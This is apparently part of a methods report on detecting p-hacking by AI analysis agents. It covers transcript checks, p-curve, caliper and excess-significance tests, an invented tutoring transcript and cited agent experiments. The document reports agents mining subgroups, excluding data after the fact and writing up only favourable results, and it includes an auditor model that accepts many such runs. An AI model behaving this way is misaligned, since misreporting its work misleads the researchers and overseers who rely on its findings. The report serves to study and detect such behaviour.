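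Suppose an auditor examines 200 runs. The agent revises its analysis in 120 of the 160 runs where the first estimate is non-significant (75%), but in only 12 of the 40 where it is significant (30%). Chance alone would almost never produce such a large difference. Under the assumptions above, these revision rates would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.1%.

Revisions within one run are not independent evidence, so the auditor should count only the first or treat them all as related. Data problems can also distort the comparison, because a miscoded variable can both make a result non-significant and give the agent a good reason to revise. One solution is to use pairs of simulated datasets that are identical except for an added effect. Both datasets then contain the same problems, so any difference in how often the agent revises must come from the results or from chance.

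Nobody appears to have published this check for analysis agents. The closest evidence comes from one pair of agents in the immigration experiment that responded differently to nearly identical estimates. The full logs could support a larger comparison, since the agents recorded a reason for every specification. However, the agents had to complete ten rounds whatever they found, so an auditor could compare what they changed but not whether they chose to stop.

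### Checking the reason for a revision

Agents usually give a reason for changing an analysis, and the auditor can often check that reason against the data or the rest of the transcript.

If the agent says it found a data error, the codebook may confirm that the value is impossible or stands for a missing answer. The correction should apply to both the treatment and control groups, and to every other analysis that uses the same variable. An agent that corrects the variable only in the analysis it wants to report has not treated the problem as a real error.

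If the agent cites a failed diagnostic test, the auditor can rerun the test and check whether the agent also ran it on other models. An agent that tests its assumptions only after disappointing results will find problems only in those analyses. Requiring a failed diagnostic before any change still limits the increase in false positives. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, freely trying different transformations raised the false-positive rate above 25%. The rate was much lower when the analyst transformed the data only after a test had rejected normality, because the simulated data were normal and seldom failed the test.

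A plan provides better evidence if the agent wrote it before seeing any estimates or group averages. It also has to be specific, as in "control for last year's test score", because an instruction like "use appropriate controls" permits almost any later choice. The auditor should also ask whether the transcript comes from the first run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration cannot protect studies that use a language model to take measurements, because researchers can run the model, look at the results and revise the analysis immediately. An agent's plan has the same weakness, since a user could learn from one run which analysis gives the result they want and put it in the prompt for the next, where it would look like a plan made in advance.

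Sometimes the user asks for the change halfway through the run. The agent may have had no part in the decision, but the p-value has the same problem if the user had already seen the result.

When the agent justifies a change with subject knowledge, the auditor could show the proposed change to someone who hasn't seen the estimates and ask whether they would make it. This would test whether the change is sensible, but not whether the agent would have made it after a different result.

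### An invented transcript, from first model to verdict

The following transcript is invented. A school district randomly offers tutoring to half of 1,200 pupils in grades 7 to 10, and a researcher asks an agent whether the tutoring improved their mathematics scores. Every statistical model controls for last year's score.

| Time | What the agent does | Pupils | Effect in points (standard error) | p-value |
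|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Writes a plan to compare all pupils, controlling for last year's score | – | – | – |
| 09:07 | Fits the planned model | 1,200 | 3.8 (5.5) | 0.49 |
| 09:08 | Removes 12 scores of 999 and refits the model | 1,188 | 0.6 (0.58) | 0.30 |
| 09:11 | Adds household income | 1,188 | 0.7 (0.57) | 0.22 |
| 09:13 | Tests each grade separately, with the smallest p-value in grade 9 | 297 | 2.0 (1.15) | 0.08 |
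| 09:16 | Removes 7 grade-9 pupils whose scores changed unusually since last year | 290 | 2.4 (1.10) | 0.03 |

In its write-up, the agent reports that tutoring raised grade-9 scores by 2.4 points. It says it controlled for last year's score and household income and removed outliers, and explains that pupils begin preparing for exams in grade 9. It doesn't mention the other grades or the earlier estimates.

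All four changes meet the conditions of the screening test. The removal of the 999s is legitimate, though, because the codebook says that 999 means the pupil missed the exam. The agent also left these values out of every later analysis. For the other three changes, the auditor reruns the final model with the earlier choices restored:

| Version of the final model | Effect in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
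| As reported | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| Without household income | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| With the 7 pupils restored | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| With all four grades, using the same outlier rule | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| With all three choices restored | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The auditor records household income as an undisclosed change with little effect. The choice of grade 9 matters much more. The agent first gave its explanation about exams after testing all four grades, and neither the plan nor the codebook mentions grade 9. Before the exclusions, the effect in grade 9 is 1.7 points larger than the average effect in the other grades, but this difference has a p-value of 0.19. Correcting the reported p-value of 0.03 for four independent grades would raise it to 0.11, even without accounting for the outlier rule.

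The agent's treatment of outliers is also hard to defend. If unusual score changes made the data unreliable, the agent should have removed them in every grade. It removed them only in the grade it was about to report, after seeing a p-value of 0.08.

The auditor concludes that the agent selectively reported its results and probably p-hacked through subgroup mining and a post hoc exclusion. The p-hacking is only probable because a single transcript can't show what the agent would have done if the first result had been significant. Either way, the write-up should lead with the planned analysis, which found an effect of 0.6 points (p = 0.30), and describe the grade-9 result as exploratory.

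### The lack of a validated detector

No detector for these three practices in agent transcripts appears to have a published error rate. In 2023, Stefan and Schönbrodt wrote that existing methods could not identify p-hacking in a single study because they all relied on the distribution of many p-values. An auditor can examine a single run through its transcript, but researchers have not shown how often the four-part test or the stronger checks would flag an honest agent or miss a dishonest one.

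The closest thing to a working detector is the AI auditor that Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used to screen 4,946 runs in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. It read each full transcript, including code and outputs, and scored the analysis on 13 aspects of its method. It rejected 23% of runs given a neutral prompt and 57% of runs whose prompt explicitly encouraged p-hacking-style exploration.

The auditor accepted 43% of the runs in which the agent had been encouraged to p-hack. This is not a miss rate, because the auditor was screening for invalid analyses, such as those with invented results or the wrong target quantity, and an agent can p-hack without making such errors. Some agents may also have ignored the encouragement. The auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs with the neutral prompt and 48% with the p-hacking prompt, but its rejection rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from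 29% to 32%. Haiku may have p-hacked less, or in ways that the auditor accepted. Bertran and colleagues also found that the prompt still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed.

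## P-curve analysis across many runs

An auditor with many runs can also check the p-values for signs of selection, because selection changes how often different values appear. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced the best-known method for this in *P-Curve* (2014). They wanted to test whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of published findings, since readers rarely see the failed studies and analyses.

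### How p-curve works

A p-curve is the distribution of the significant p-values from a set of independent findings. The auditor first discards every value above 0.05, because researchers often leave such results unpublished and nobody knows how many are missing. The shape of the remaining values depends on the effects and on how the researchers behaved:

- With no effect and no p-hacking, the curve is flat, because p-values are then uniform.
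- With a real effect, it is right-skewed, with more values near zero than near 0.05. In studies with 20 participants per group and 46% power, about six p-values fall below 0.01 for every one between 0.04 and 0.05. At 79% power, about 18 do.
- With no effect and intense p-hacking, it can be left-skewed, with more values just below 0.05.

To test for right skew, the auditor rescales each p-value:

pp = p / 0.05

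A p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.2, because a fifth of significant p-values would be that low if there were no effect. The rescaled values are uniform between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, so Fisher's method can combine n of them into one statistic:

X² = −2 × [ln(pp₁) + ln(pp₂) + … + ln(ppₙ)]

The auditor compares X² with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. For example, if three studies have p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04, the rescaled values are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8, X² is 14.71, and the overall p-value is 0.023. Simonsohn and colleagues say such a set has "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting alone is not enough to explain it.

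If the curve is not significantly right-skewed, there may be no effect, or too few p-values to detect one. The auditor therefore also tests whether the curve is flatter than studies with 33% power would produce. For p-values of 0.040, 0.045 and 0.049, this test gives p = 0.003, and the auditor concludes that the set lacks evidential value. For 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, neither test is significant, and the auditor can't draw a conclusion.

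Treating left skew as a sign of p-hacking assumes that researchers usually stop p-hacking once they reach significance. Simonsohn and colleagues suspect this is true, and that p-values therefore tend to end up just under the threshold. They simulated a researcher who tests 20 participants per group and adds five more to each after every non-significant result, up to 40 per group. With no true effect, the p-curve was left-skewed.

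They also tried the method on 20 published psychology experiments with random assignment whose authors reported results only with a covariate. They suspected that many of these authors had added the covariate after a simpler analysis failed. The p-curve for these experiments was significantly left-skewed (p = 0.031), while the p-curve for 20 studies from the same journal without words such as "covariate" or "excluded" was strongly right-skewed. The comparison supports their suspicion about covariates, but it can't show which authors had p-hacked.

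### What different search rules produce

An agent may search differently from the way Simonsohn and colleagues simulated. It usually has a fixed dataset, so it can't recruit more participants, but it can run many analyses in one loop and look at all the results before choosing.

If there is no effect and the agent runs independent tests until one gives a p-value below 0.05, the p-curve across many runs is flat. Each test's p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent stops at the first one below 0.05, so the accepted value is uniform between 0 and 0.05. This is true however many tests the agent ran before stopping.

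Now suppose the agent runs k independent tests and reports the smallest p-value. As in the Šidák correction,

Pr(smallest p ≤ u) = 1 − (1 − u)^k

Differentiating gives the density of the reported p-value:

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

If a model runs k independent tests where no effect exists and reports only the smallest p-value, the density of the reported p-values is highest at zero and falls steadily, so the p-curve is right-skewed despite the absence of an effect. The share of significant values below 0.025 is (1 − 0.975^k)/(1 − 0.95^k), which is 53% for 5 tests and 62% for 20.

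An agent that reports its best result can appear to have found real evidence. With 20 tests per run and 50 significant runs, the right-skew test would be significant about half the time. With 100 significant runs, that rises to about three-quarters, so collecting more runs makes the mistake more likely.

A more extensive search needs far fewer runs to pass the right-skew test. GPT-6-Luna's 98% false-positive rate in the simulated employment trial equals the rate from reporting the smallest p-value of 76 independent tests. A search of that size would put 87% of significant p-values below 0.025, and a set of 20 significant p-values would pass the test more than 90% of the time. Simonsohn and colleagues found that 20 intensely p-hacked studies of a nonexistent effect almost never pass, but their simulated researcher stopped at the first significant result instead of picking the smallest p-value.

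Weaker selection produces a curve that is almost flat. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a selector that reports the smallest of six independent p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The chance that its reported p-value is at most u is

0.2u + 0.8[1 − (1 − u)^6]

This selector produces a false positive in 22% of datasets, more than four times the nominal rate. But only 53% of its significant p-values fall below 0.025, so an auditor would need very many runs to distinguish its p-curve from a flat one.

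Correlated tests can instead skew the curve left if the agent stops as soon as it gets a significant result. An agent that gets p = 0.06 and then adds a covariate will probably get a similar p-value, so if the new result is significant, it is likely to be only just significant. Simonsohn and colleagues identify the correlation between the p-values of consecutive analyses as the key parameter determining how p-hacking affects the curve.

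Even then, producing a left-skewed p-curve can require many failed studies. Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) simulated a researcher who kept adding participants and testing again, up to a total of 200. Only 25% of the studies reached significance, so a researcher using this strategy would have to hide three out of four. An agent, however, can make dozens of attempts on data it already has.

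### Looking for a jump at 0.05

In a caliper test, the auditor counts the results in a narrow band on either side of 0.05 and checks whether too many are on the significant side. Unlike p-curve, the test uses results just above 0.05. Journals may not publish these, but the auditor can get them from agents' runs.

This test can detect an agent that stops at its first significant result. Suppose the agent runs up to five independent tests and reports the last one if none is significant. Stopping this way shifts many reported p-values from above 0.05 to below it, so 85% of those between 0.045 and 0.055 are under 0.05. An agent that reports the smallest of five p-values has the same false-positive rate, but its curve has no jump at the threshold.

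The percentages below follow from the formulas above and, for the real effect, from a two-sided test of a normally distributed estimate:

| What the agent reports | Runs with a significant result | Significant p-values below 0.025 | Values from 0.045 to 0.055 that are below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test, no effect | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| First significant result in up to 5 tests, no effect | 23% | 50% | 85% |
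| Smallest p-value of 5, no effect | 23% | 53% | 51% |
| Smallest p-value of 20, no effect | 64% | 62% | 52% |
| Smallest p-value of 76, no effect | 98% | 87% | 60% |
| One planned test, real effect, 80% power | 80% | 89% | 53% |

The share of significant p-values that fall below 0.025 is almost the same for an agent that reports the best of 76 tests on noise as for an honest agent studying a real effect. The caliper figures differ somewhat more, but fewer than 2% of the searching agent's p-values fall in the caliper band, so the auditor would have few values to count.

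### Using runs in place of studies

P-curve assumes that the findings are statistically independent, but repeated runs on one dataset are not. Suppose a dataset with no effect happens to give p = 0.01 for debt, and ten runs all produce this value. The right-skew test gives p = 0.20 if the value is entered once and p = 0.04 if it is entered ten times, although the auditor has learned nothing new about debt.

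The p-curve should therefore include one run from each separate dataset or fresh sample. If the auditor has several runs per dataset, they should choose one by a rule fixed in advance, such as using the earliest. The 100 simulated employment trials meet this requirement because Gunsilius and colleagues generated each one separately. Their reruns on subsamples of a single dataset do not, because the subsamples share participants and any chance pattern in the parent dataset.

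An auditor with only one real dataset could split it into groups that don't overlap and run the agent on each, but each test would have much less power. A test with 80% power on 2,000 participants has only about 10% power on 100. Running the agent on 20 groups of 100 would produce about two significant p-values from that test, too few for a useful curve.

Each run should also contribute only one claim, because many write-ups contain several p-values for related outcomes, and these are not independent. The auditor needs a rule for choosing the claim, such as taking the first effect in the opening of the write-up. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend making one curve from the first eligible p-value in each study and another from the last, to see whether the choice matters. They also recommend recalculating p-values from the test statistics and publishing a table that shows which result the analyst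 took from each study. Agents sometimes correct for multiple testing, so the auditor should not mix corrected and uncorrected values in one curve.

The chosen p-value has to test the actual claim. If an agent writes that a program helps parents more than other participants, the p-value should come from the test of the difference between the groups. That difference is usually significant only when the p-value for parents alone is very low, so using the p-values for parents can create right skew even when there is no real difference. A human author may not have reported the test of the difference, but an auditor with the agent's code and data can run it.

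A right-skewed p-curve is harder to interpret when the pooled runs differ in effect and sample size. If an auditor pools runs on 50 questions and five of the effects are real and strong, the curve may be clearly right-skewed even if all the other findings are false. Replication Index's *P-Curve Does Not Detect P-Hacking* (2025) explains that the null hypothesis is that every significant result in the set is a false positive. Rejecting it shows that at least one is not, but doesn't identify which. Grouping runs by question is more useful, provided the auditor chooses the groups before seeing the p-values.

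Right skew can also come from a flaw shared by all the studies. In an example from Simonsohn and colleagues, people assigned to eat eggs are also asked to exercise more. Such studies could produce a strongly right-skewed curve even if eggs had no effect on health. Agents that analyse observational data with the same missing control variable would have the same problem.

### Criticisms of the tests

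In 2015, Rolf Ulrich and Jeff Miller argued that the original p-curve tests fail to detect a researcher who runs several tests and reports only the smallest p-value, as Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) recount in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson replied the same year in "Better P-curves". They accepted that some researchers aim for p-values well below 0.05 and added a "half p-curve", which uses only values below 0.025. Under their new rule, a set has evidential value if the half curve's right-skew test gives p below 0.05, or if the tests for the full and half curves both give p below 0.1.

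The half curve reduces the problem but does not remove it. When an agent reports the smallest of 20 independent p-values, 56% of the values in the half curve fall in its lower half, compared with 62% for the full curve. When it reports the smallest of 76, the half-curve share is 72%. The smallest of k p-values has density k(1 − p)^(k − 1), which falls throughout its range, so lowering the cut-off further cannot make the curve completely flat.

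"Better P-curves" also replaced Fisher's method with Stouffer's to make the test less sensitive to a few extreme results. Stouffer's method converts each rescaled p-value to a normal score before combining them. But a p-value just under 0.05 has a rescaled value close to 1, and its normal score can be large enough to cancel strong evidence from other studies. Morey and Davis-Stober give an example with z-statistics of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, for which the new test gives p = 0.048. Rounding the last statistic to 1.96 raises the p-value to 0.198. Fisher's method gives about 0.001 in both cases.

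The rule that combines the full and half curves can also make a set of studies look weaker when the evidence from one of them gets stronger. If a study's p-value falls from just above 0.025 to just below it, the study enters the half curve as a borderline result and can reverse the overall verdict. Morey and Davis-Stober also point out that the procedure doesn't measure skew directly. It adds up transformed p-values, so a set of identical values, which has no skew, can pass.

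They recommend against using the tests in their current form. The right-skew test from 2014 fares best in their analysis, but they advise avoiding even that until statisticians understand it better. This objection is stronger than Ulrich and Miller's because it applies even if nobody p-hacked.

Morey and Davis-Stober also examined the p-curve analyses in 186 papers that cite "Better P-curves". The test for evidential value was significant in 84.4%, and the tests indicated a lack of evidential value in only 4.4%. The literatures analyzed may mostly contain real effects, but an auditor shouldn't expect p-curve to expose bad research often.

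Other critics question which p-values go into a p-curve and how its shape is interpreted. According to Morey and Davis-Stober, Edgar Erdfelder and Daniel Heck described conditions in which right skew does not indicate real evidence, and conservative reporting practices that produce left skew without p-hacking. Dorothy Bishop and Paul Thompson raised related problems in 2016, including some with p-values collected by text-mining. An auditor who automatically extracts every p-value from a set of write-ups would mix main findings with balance checks and diagnostic tests. The choice of studies can also change the result. In a dispute over whether expansive postures make people feel and act more powerful, one team found no evidential value in 34 studies, and another found it in a set of 55 that included those 34.

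Graham Elliott, Nikolay Kudrin and Kaspar Wüthrich developed sharper tests for p-hacking in 2022. Without p-hacking, p-values should not become more common as they increase, so a rise in the curve suggests p-hacking. For t-tests, they also derived upper limits on how common particular p-values can be without p-hacking. In a companion paper, they found that such tests can have low power, and that their power depends heavily on how researchers p-hack.

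Reporting the smallest of many p-values produces no rise, but it can break an upper limit. For a two-sided test of a normally distributed estimate, the density of the p-value at 0.05 is

[φ(1.96 − h) + φ(1.96 + h)] / [2φ(1.96)]

where h is the true effect divided by its standard error and φ is the standard normal density. This is 1 when there is no effect and never exceeds about 3.4. In any collection of planned tests, whatever their effects, at most about 3.4% of p-values should therefore fall between 0.045 and 0.055, apart from chance variation. An agent that reports the smallest of 20 puts 7.6% there. For the smallest of 76, the excess is closer to zero, with 37% of values between 0.005 and 0.015 and a limit of about 15%.

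These percentages count all runs, including those without a significant result. Journals rarely provide all of these, but an auditor who runs the agent can keep every result. The check would still miss weak selection. If an agent reports the smallest of five p-values, about 4.1% of its reported values fall in the band around 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from 3.4% without thousands of runs.

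### When nearly every p-value is close to zero

P-curve can also fail when studies are too large. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 291 estimates from 42 studies of how much pupils' learning suffered during the pandemic. The median sample had 50,000 pupils and the largest had almost 11 million.

With samples this large, even modest effects have tiny p-values. The software recorded 61 p-values as zero because they were so small, and about 175 more were below 0.001, together making up about 81% of the estimates. The curve was extremely right-skewed, but Luskova and colleagues did not report a formal test because they judged the distribution uninformative about selective reporting. A researcher with millions of observations doesn't need to p-hack to reach significance, but could still choose the specification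 with the largest learning loss.

The caliper test also had little data. Only three estimates fell within 0.10 of the significance threshold of z = −1.96, the band that Luskova and colleagues treat as standard, and two of those were non-significant. When the researchers widened the band to 0.40, it contained 16 estimates, 11 of them significant, which was weak evidence of bunching. At 0.50 the evidence disappeared. They also cite Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, who warn that bunching can occur without p-hacking if many studies have similar power or sample sizes.

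Other methods of correcting for selection gave a clearer answer. Luskova and colleagues tried several and preferred an estimate of about −0.12 standard deviations, compared with −0.14 before correction. The learning loss appears to be real, though published estimates may exaggerate it slightly. When agents analyse large administrative datasets, almost all the p-values they report may be near zero, so an auditor should likewise examine the sizes of the estimates.

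### Comparing the reported tests with all the tests

An auditor with the transcripts can recover many of the non-significant p-values that p-curve leaves out, then draw one curve for all the tests the agents ran and another for the tests they reported.

Suppose an agent runs the same 18 tests on each of 100 datasets with no effect and reports the smallest p-value from each dataset. Assume for simplicity that the tests are independent. The 1,800 tests should produce about 90 p-values below 0.05, half of them below 0.025. The agent should report about 60 p-values below 0.05, 61% of them below 0.025. The p-curve is right-skewed for the reported tests but flat for all tests, so selection explains the skew better than a real effect does.

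If the program really changed one of the 18 outcomes, and the test of that outcome had 80% power, the curve of all tests would also be right-skewed. About 165 tests would be significant, and 69% of those would have p-values below 0.025. The auditor could then draw a separate curve for each outcome across the 100 datasets to find the one responsible. These curves can cover the whole range from 0 to 1 because the auditor also has the non-significant results.

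The comparison works best for tests that the agent would have run regardless of its earlier results. If an agent picks the subgroup with the lowest p-value and then tries three outlier rules on it, the later p-values will also tend to be low, and including them would make the curve of all tests right-skewed. The auditor could restrict the curve to tests of outcomes listed in the codebook and run any that are missing from a transcript. Tests on the same dataset are correlated, so estimates of uncertainty should treat each dataset as one unit.

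If the agent always reports the smallest of k independent p-values, the auditor can instead correct each reported value with the Šidák formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, before drawing the curve. Under the null hypothesis, the corrected values are exactly uniform. A reported value of 0.025 from 20 tests becomes 0.40 and is excluded from the curve. As before, the correction requires an accurate count of the tests, and the number of tests must not depend on their results.

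It is unclear whether anyone has published a p-curve of agent runs. Gunsilius and colleagues have suitable data from simulated trials of an employment program, with one original run on each of 100 datasets. GPT-6-Luna alone produced 97 significant findings in 99 usable runs, with its code failing on the other dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate selection by agents as a pile of p-values near zero. If the actual values follow that pattern, an auditor using the right-skew test would conclude that some of the findings were real, even though the program had no effect on anything.

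## Testing for too many significant results across runs

If an auditor knows how many significant results to expect, counting them can expose a search for significance even when the p-curve looks like evidence of a real effect. GPT-6-Luna produced 97 significant findings in 99 datasets with no effect, where tests chosen in advance would have produced about five.

The excess-significance test formalizes this comparison. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) proposed it in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings* and first applied it to published clinical trials.

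### Comparing the observed number with the expected number

If nobody selects results, each test comes out significant with a probability equal to its power. The expected number of significant results in n tests is therefore the sum of their powers:

E = (1 − β₁) + (1 − β₂) + … + (1 − βₙ)

Here 1 − βᵢ is the power of test i. The auditor counts the significant results, O, and calculates

A = (O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(n − E)

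The first term compares the observed and expected numbers of significant results, and the second does the same for non-significant results. The auditor then compares A with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

Suppose an agent has produced 40 write-ups, each on a different question and a separate dataset, and a planned test of each question would have a power of 0.3. The expected number of significant results, E, is 12. If the observed number, O, is 22, then A is 100/12 + 100/28, or about 11.9, which gives a p-value of 0.0006. A shortage of significant results would also make A large, so the auditor should check that O is greater than E.

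The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed power. If the power were 0.45, E would be 18, A would be 1.6, and the p-value would be 0.20. The excess is no longer significant at the 10% level once the assumed power rises above about 0.42. *Test of Excess Significance*, the documentation for a function in the R package metafor, describes a similar calculation. The function finds the true effect size that would make the test's p-value exactly 0.10, so readers can judge whether an effect of that size is plausible.

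A single question rarely has enough studies for a sensitive test, so Ioannidis and Trikalinos recommend combining related meta-analyses. *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases* adds up O and E across many meta-analyses. An auditor can likewise add up O and E across questions.

### Power estimated from inflated effects

Nobody knows the true effects in a published literature, so researchers usually estimate power from the reported effects. Selection for significance inflates those effects and therefore the estimated power, which makes a large number of significant results look normal.

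Suppose five runs on separate datasets with no effect all report a significant benefit, and in each run the agent stopped at its first significant result. Their test statistics will average about 2.34. If that were the true effect divided by its standard error, each test would have about 65% power, and all five would be significant 11% of the time, which does not seem very unusual. But the real chance that five planned tests on these datasets would all be significant is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

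Vandekerckhove, Guan and Styrcula (2013), in *The consistency test may be too weak to be useful*, demonstrated the problem with simulated literatures of 50,000 papers. They removed every non-significant study and then applied the test to each paper. When the true effect was zero, this removed 98% of the studies, yet the test flagged far fewer than 1% of the rest as suspicious. It flagged 4% when the true effect was medium-sized. The most biased papers reported large effects, so they appeared to have high power.

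An auditor who assumes one common effect can mistake variation in the true effects for selection. According to Replication Index's *Power Failure*, a newer version of the test corrects for this variation but loses much of its sensitivity. In simulations where 80% of non-significant results were missing, the newer version detected the selection 30% of the time, while a test that estimated power separately for each study detected it 98% of the time. Both tests had low power when half of the non-significant results were missing, so a literature that passes may still be heavily selected.

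Planted-null datasets remove the need to estimate power. The effect is zero, so a valid test has a 5% chance of a significant result, and E is exactly 0.05n. With 40 separate datasets, E is 2. Chi-squared is a poor approximation when E is this small, so the auditor should use the binomial distribution. If the agent reports nine significant results, the probability of at least that many by chance is

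Pr(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.00013, summing from k = 9 to 40

C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k datasets from 40. The chi-squared version would give a p-value of about 0.0000004, which greatly overstates the evidence.

The agent's tests could still be faulty, so the auditor should also check them on new planted-null data, as Gunsilius and colleagues did. Even at the highest false-positive rate they found, 5.9%, nine or more significant results in 40 datasets would occur only about 0.04% of the time.

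### Why 40 runs on one dataset are not 40 tests

Like p-curve, the binomial calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the auditor instead runs an agent 40 times on one planted-null dataset, and the agent performs the same planned test every time. There is a 95% chance that no run will be significant and a 5% chance that all 40 will be. In the second case, the calculation would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵², although the agent did nothing wrong.

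Agents usually vary their analyses, so repeated runs are only partly redundant. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household or town give similar answers. With N runs in total and m runs per dataset, the effective number of independent runs is roughly

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes (significant or not) of two runs on the same dataset. If ρ is 0.5, 40 runs on one dataset are worth about two independent runs. Four runs on each of ten datasets are worth 16. The auditor therefore learns more about the false-positive rate from additional datasets than from additional runs.

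An auditor with only one real dataset can create many planted nulls by reshuffling the treatment labels before every run. In a randomised trial, each shuffle is an independent random assignment. The resulting false-positive rate applies only to that trial.

### Objections to the test

Much of the criticism concerns the psychologist Gregory Francis, who used the test to question individual articles. Francis (2013), in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias*, argues that experiments should sometimes fail even when an effect is real, so an unbroken run of successes can be "too good to be true". He multiplies the estimated powers of an article's experiments to find the chance that all would succeed, and treats a chance below 10% as a sign of bias. For example, four experiments with a power of 0.5 each would all succeed only about 6% of the time.

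Uri Simonsohn, one of the developers of p-curve, called Francis's critiques "ironically biased by cherry picking" in *It Does Not Follow* (Simonsohn, 2012). If a critic tests many articles and publishes only the suspicious results, the critic's own p-values are subject to selection. In *The Greg Francis critiques*, a mailing-list discussion that Simonsohn (2012) started, Joachim Vandekerckhove replied that each critique concerned one article and claimed nothing about others. Francis later accepted that his individual critiques could not show how common bias was.

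This reply doesn't help a reader who sees one suspicious result and doesn't know how many the critic examined. Suppose an auditor tests 20 honest agents on 40 planted-null datasets each and treats five or more significant results as suspicious. Each agent has a 4.8% chance of looking suspicious, but the chance that at least one does is 63%. The auditor could list the agents in advance, publish every result, and divide the 5% threshold for suspicion by 20, which raises the cut-off to eight significant results. *It really just does not follow, comments on Francis (2013)* (Simonsohn, 2013) argues that developers of statistical tools should build in safeguards of this kind.

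*Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* (Etz, 2014) also recounts Simonsohn's point that statistically significant bias may be too small to matter. Francis conceded in the comments that he had no measure of the bias's size, but argued that authors are responsible for presenting results that don't appear biased. Planted nulls partly answer Simonsohn's objection because they let the auditor report the false-positive rate itself. Nine significant results in 40 datasets is a rate of 22.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 38%.

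Richard Morey argues in *Statistical alchemy and the "test for excess significance"* (Morey, 2015) that the formula for E ignores how researchers decide when to stop. For *The TES Challenge to Greg Francis* (Morey, 2015), he simulated a million series of studies with a power of 0.5. In each series, the researcher ran studies until one was not significant and then published them all. Every series of five studies therefore contained exactly one non-significant result, although the formula predicts 2.5.

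Francis replied that about half of all the simulated studies were significant, as expected, and that looking only at series of five meant ignoring the rest. Both are right about the simulation, because the formula holds for the whole collection but fails for a series whose length depended on its results. An article with five experiments may be such a series, and readers usually can't tell. An auditor of agents can avoid the problem by fixing the number of datasets in advance and counting every run.

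Morey also asks which population the test describes, since an excess of significant results in one set of studies might be evidence about a laboratory, a field or all of science. Francis replied that the original authors' theoretical claim determines which studies belong in the set. For agents, the auditor defines the population by choosing the language model, prompt, software and method of generating datasets, and the result applies to further runs under those conditions.

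Etz raises a more basic objection, that testing for bias is pointless because everyone already knows that publication is biased. Francis answers that readers who know a field is biased still don't know which articles to trust. The objection is weaker for agents, since even a single model's behaviour varies so much between tasks.

Even when the auditor meets all these conditions, an excess shows only that something in the set produced too many significant results, not which runs are responsible. If an agent reports nine significant results where two were expected, all nine are false positives, but an honest agent might have produced some of them, and the auditor can't tell which ones from the count.

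### The test of insufficient variance and z-curve

Two related methods use the sizes of the p-values as well as the number of significant results. In Ulrich Schimmack's test of insufficient variance, the auditor converts each p-value to a z-score whose sign gives the direction of the effect. Without selection, z-scores from independent tests should have a variance of at least 1, because sampling error alone contributes that much. Selecting for significance removes the low scores and reduces the variance.

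For example, five studies report effects in the same direction, with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.045. Their z-scores range only from 2.0 to 2.6 and have a variance of 0.05. Multiplying the variance by 4, the number of studies minus one, gives 0.21. A chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom is that small only 0.5% of the time.

This method can also catch some searches that p-curve misses. If an agent runs 76 independent tests on noise and always reports the most favourable one, the reported z-scores across many datasets have a variance of about 0.2. But if the agent reports the strongest result in either direction, the mixture of large positive and negative scores has a variance well above 1, and the method fails. Differences in the true effects raise the variance too and can hide selection. Repeated runs on one dataset lower the variance even when the agent is honest.

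Z-curve estimates how many non-significant results are missing. The auditor fits a statistical model to the z-scores of the significant results and uses it to predict the non-significant ones. This gives an expected discovery rate, the estimated average power of all the tests, including unreported ones. If the observed share of significant results is much higher than this rate, some non-significant results are probably missing.

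In a simulation without selection, *Power Failure* reports an expected rate of significant results of 53% and an observed rate of 54%, but the estimate was very uncertain even with 100 significant results. The prediction can also be wrong in real data. For clinical trials in the Cochrane database, Replication Index reports an expected rate of 38%, but only 26% of the results were significant.

Like p-curve, z-curve would probably work poorly when an agent reports the smallest of many p-values. An auditor who has every run on a set of planted-null datasets doesn't need to predict missing results and can use the simpler binomial test.

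### How many datasets are needed

The number of datasets depends on how small an excess the auditor wants to detect. Suppose an agent's true false-positive rate is 10%, twice the nominal rate, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the excess with a one-sided test at the 5% level. A standard approximation for the number of datasets is

n = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)²

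This gives about 150 datasets. An exact calculation gives about 170, because the number of significant results must be a whole number and the auditor therefore cannot set the false-alarm rate at exactly 5%. With 170 datasets, the auditor treats 14 or more significant results as an excess.

| Agent's true false-positive rate | Chance of detecting an excess with 40 datasets (5 or more significant) | Chance with 170 datasets (14 or more significant) |
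|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% (false alarm) | 4.7% (false alarm) |
| 10% | 37% | 81% |
| 20% | 92% | Over 99% |

Testing forty datasets is therefore enough to detect a serious problem but will usually miss a doubling of the error rate. Detecting extreme selection takes only a few datasets. Even at Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 54%, the lowest in the simulated employment trial, a test on five datasets with a cut-off of two significant results would detect an excess 86% of the time.

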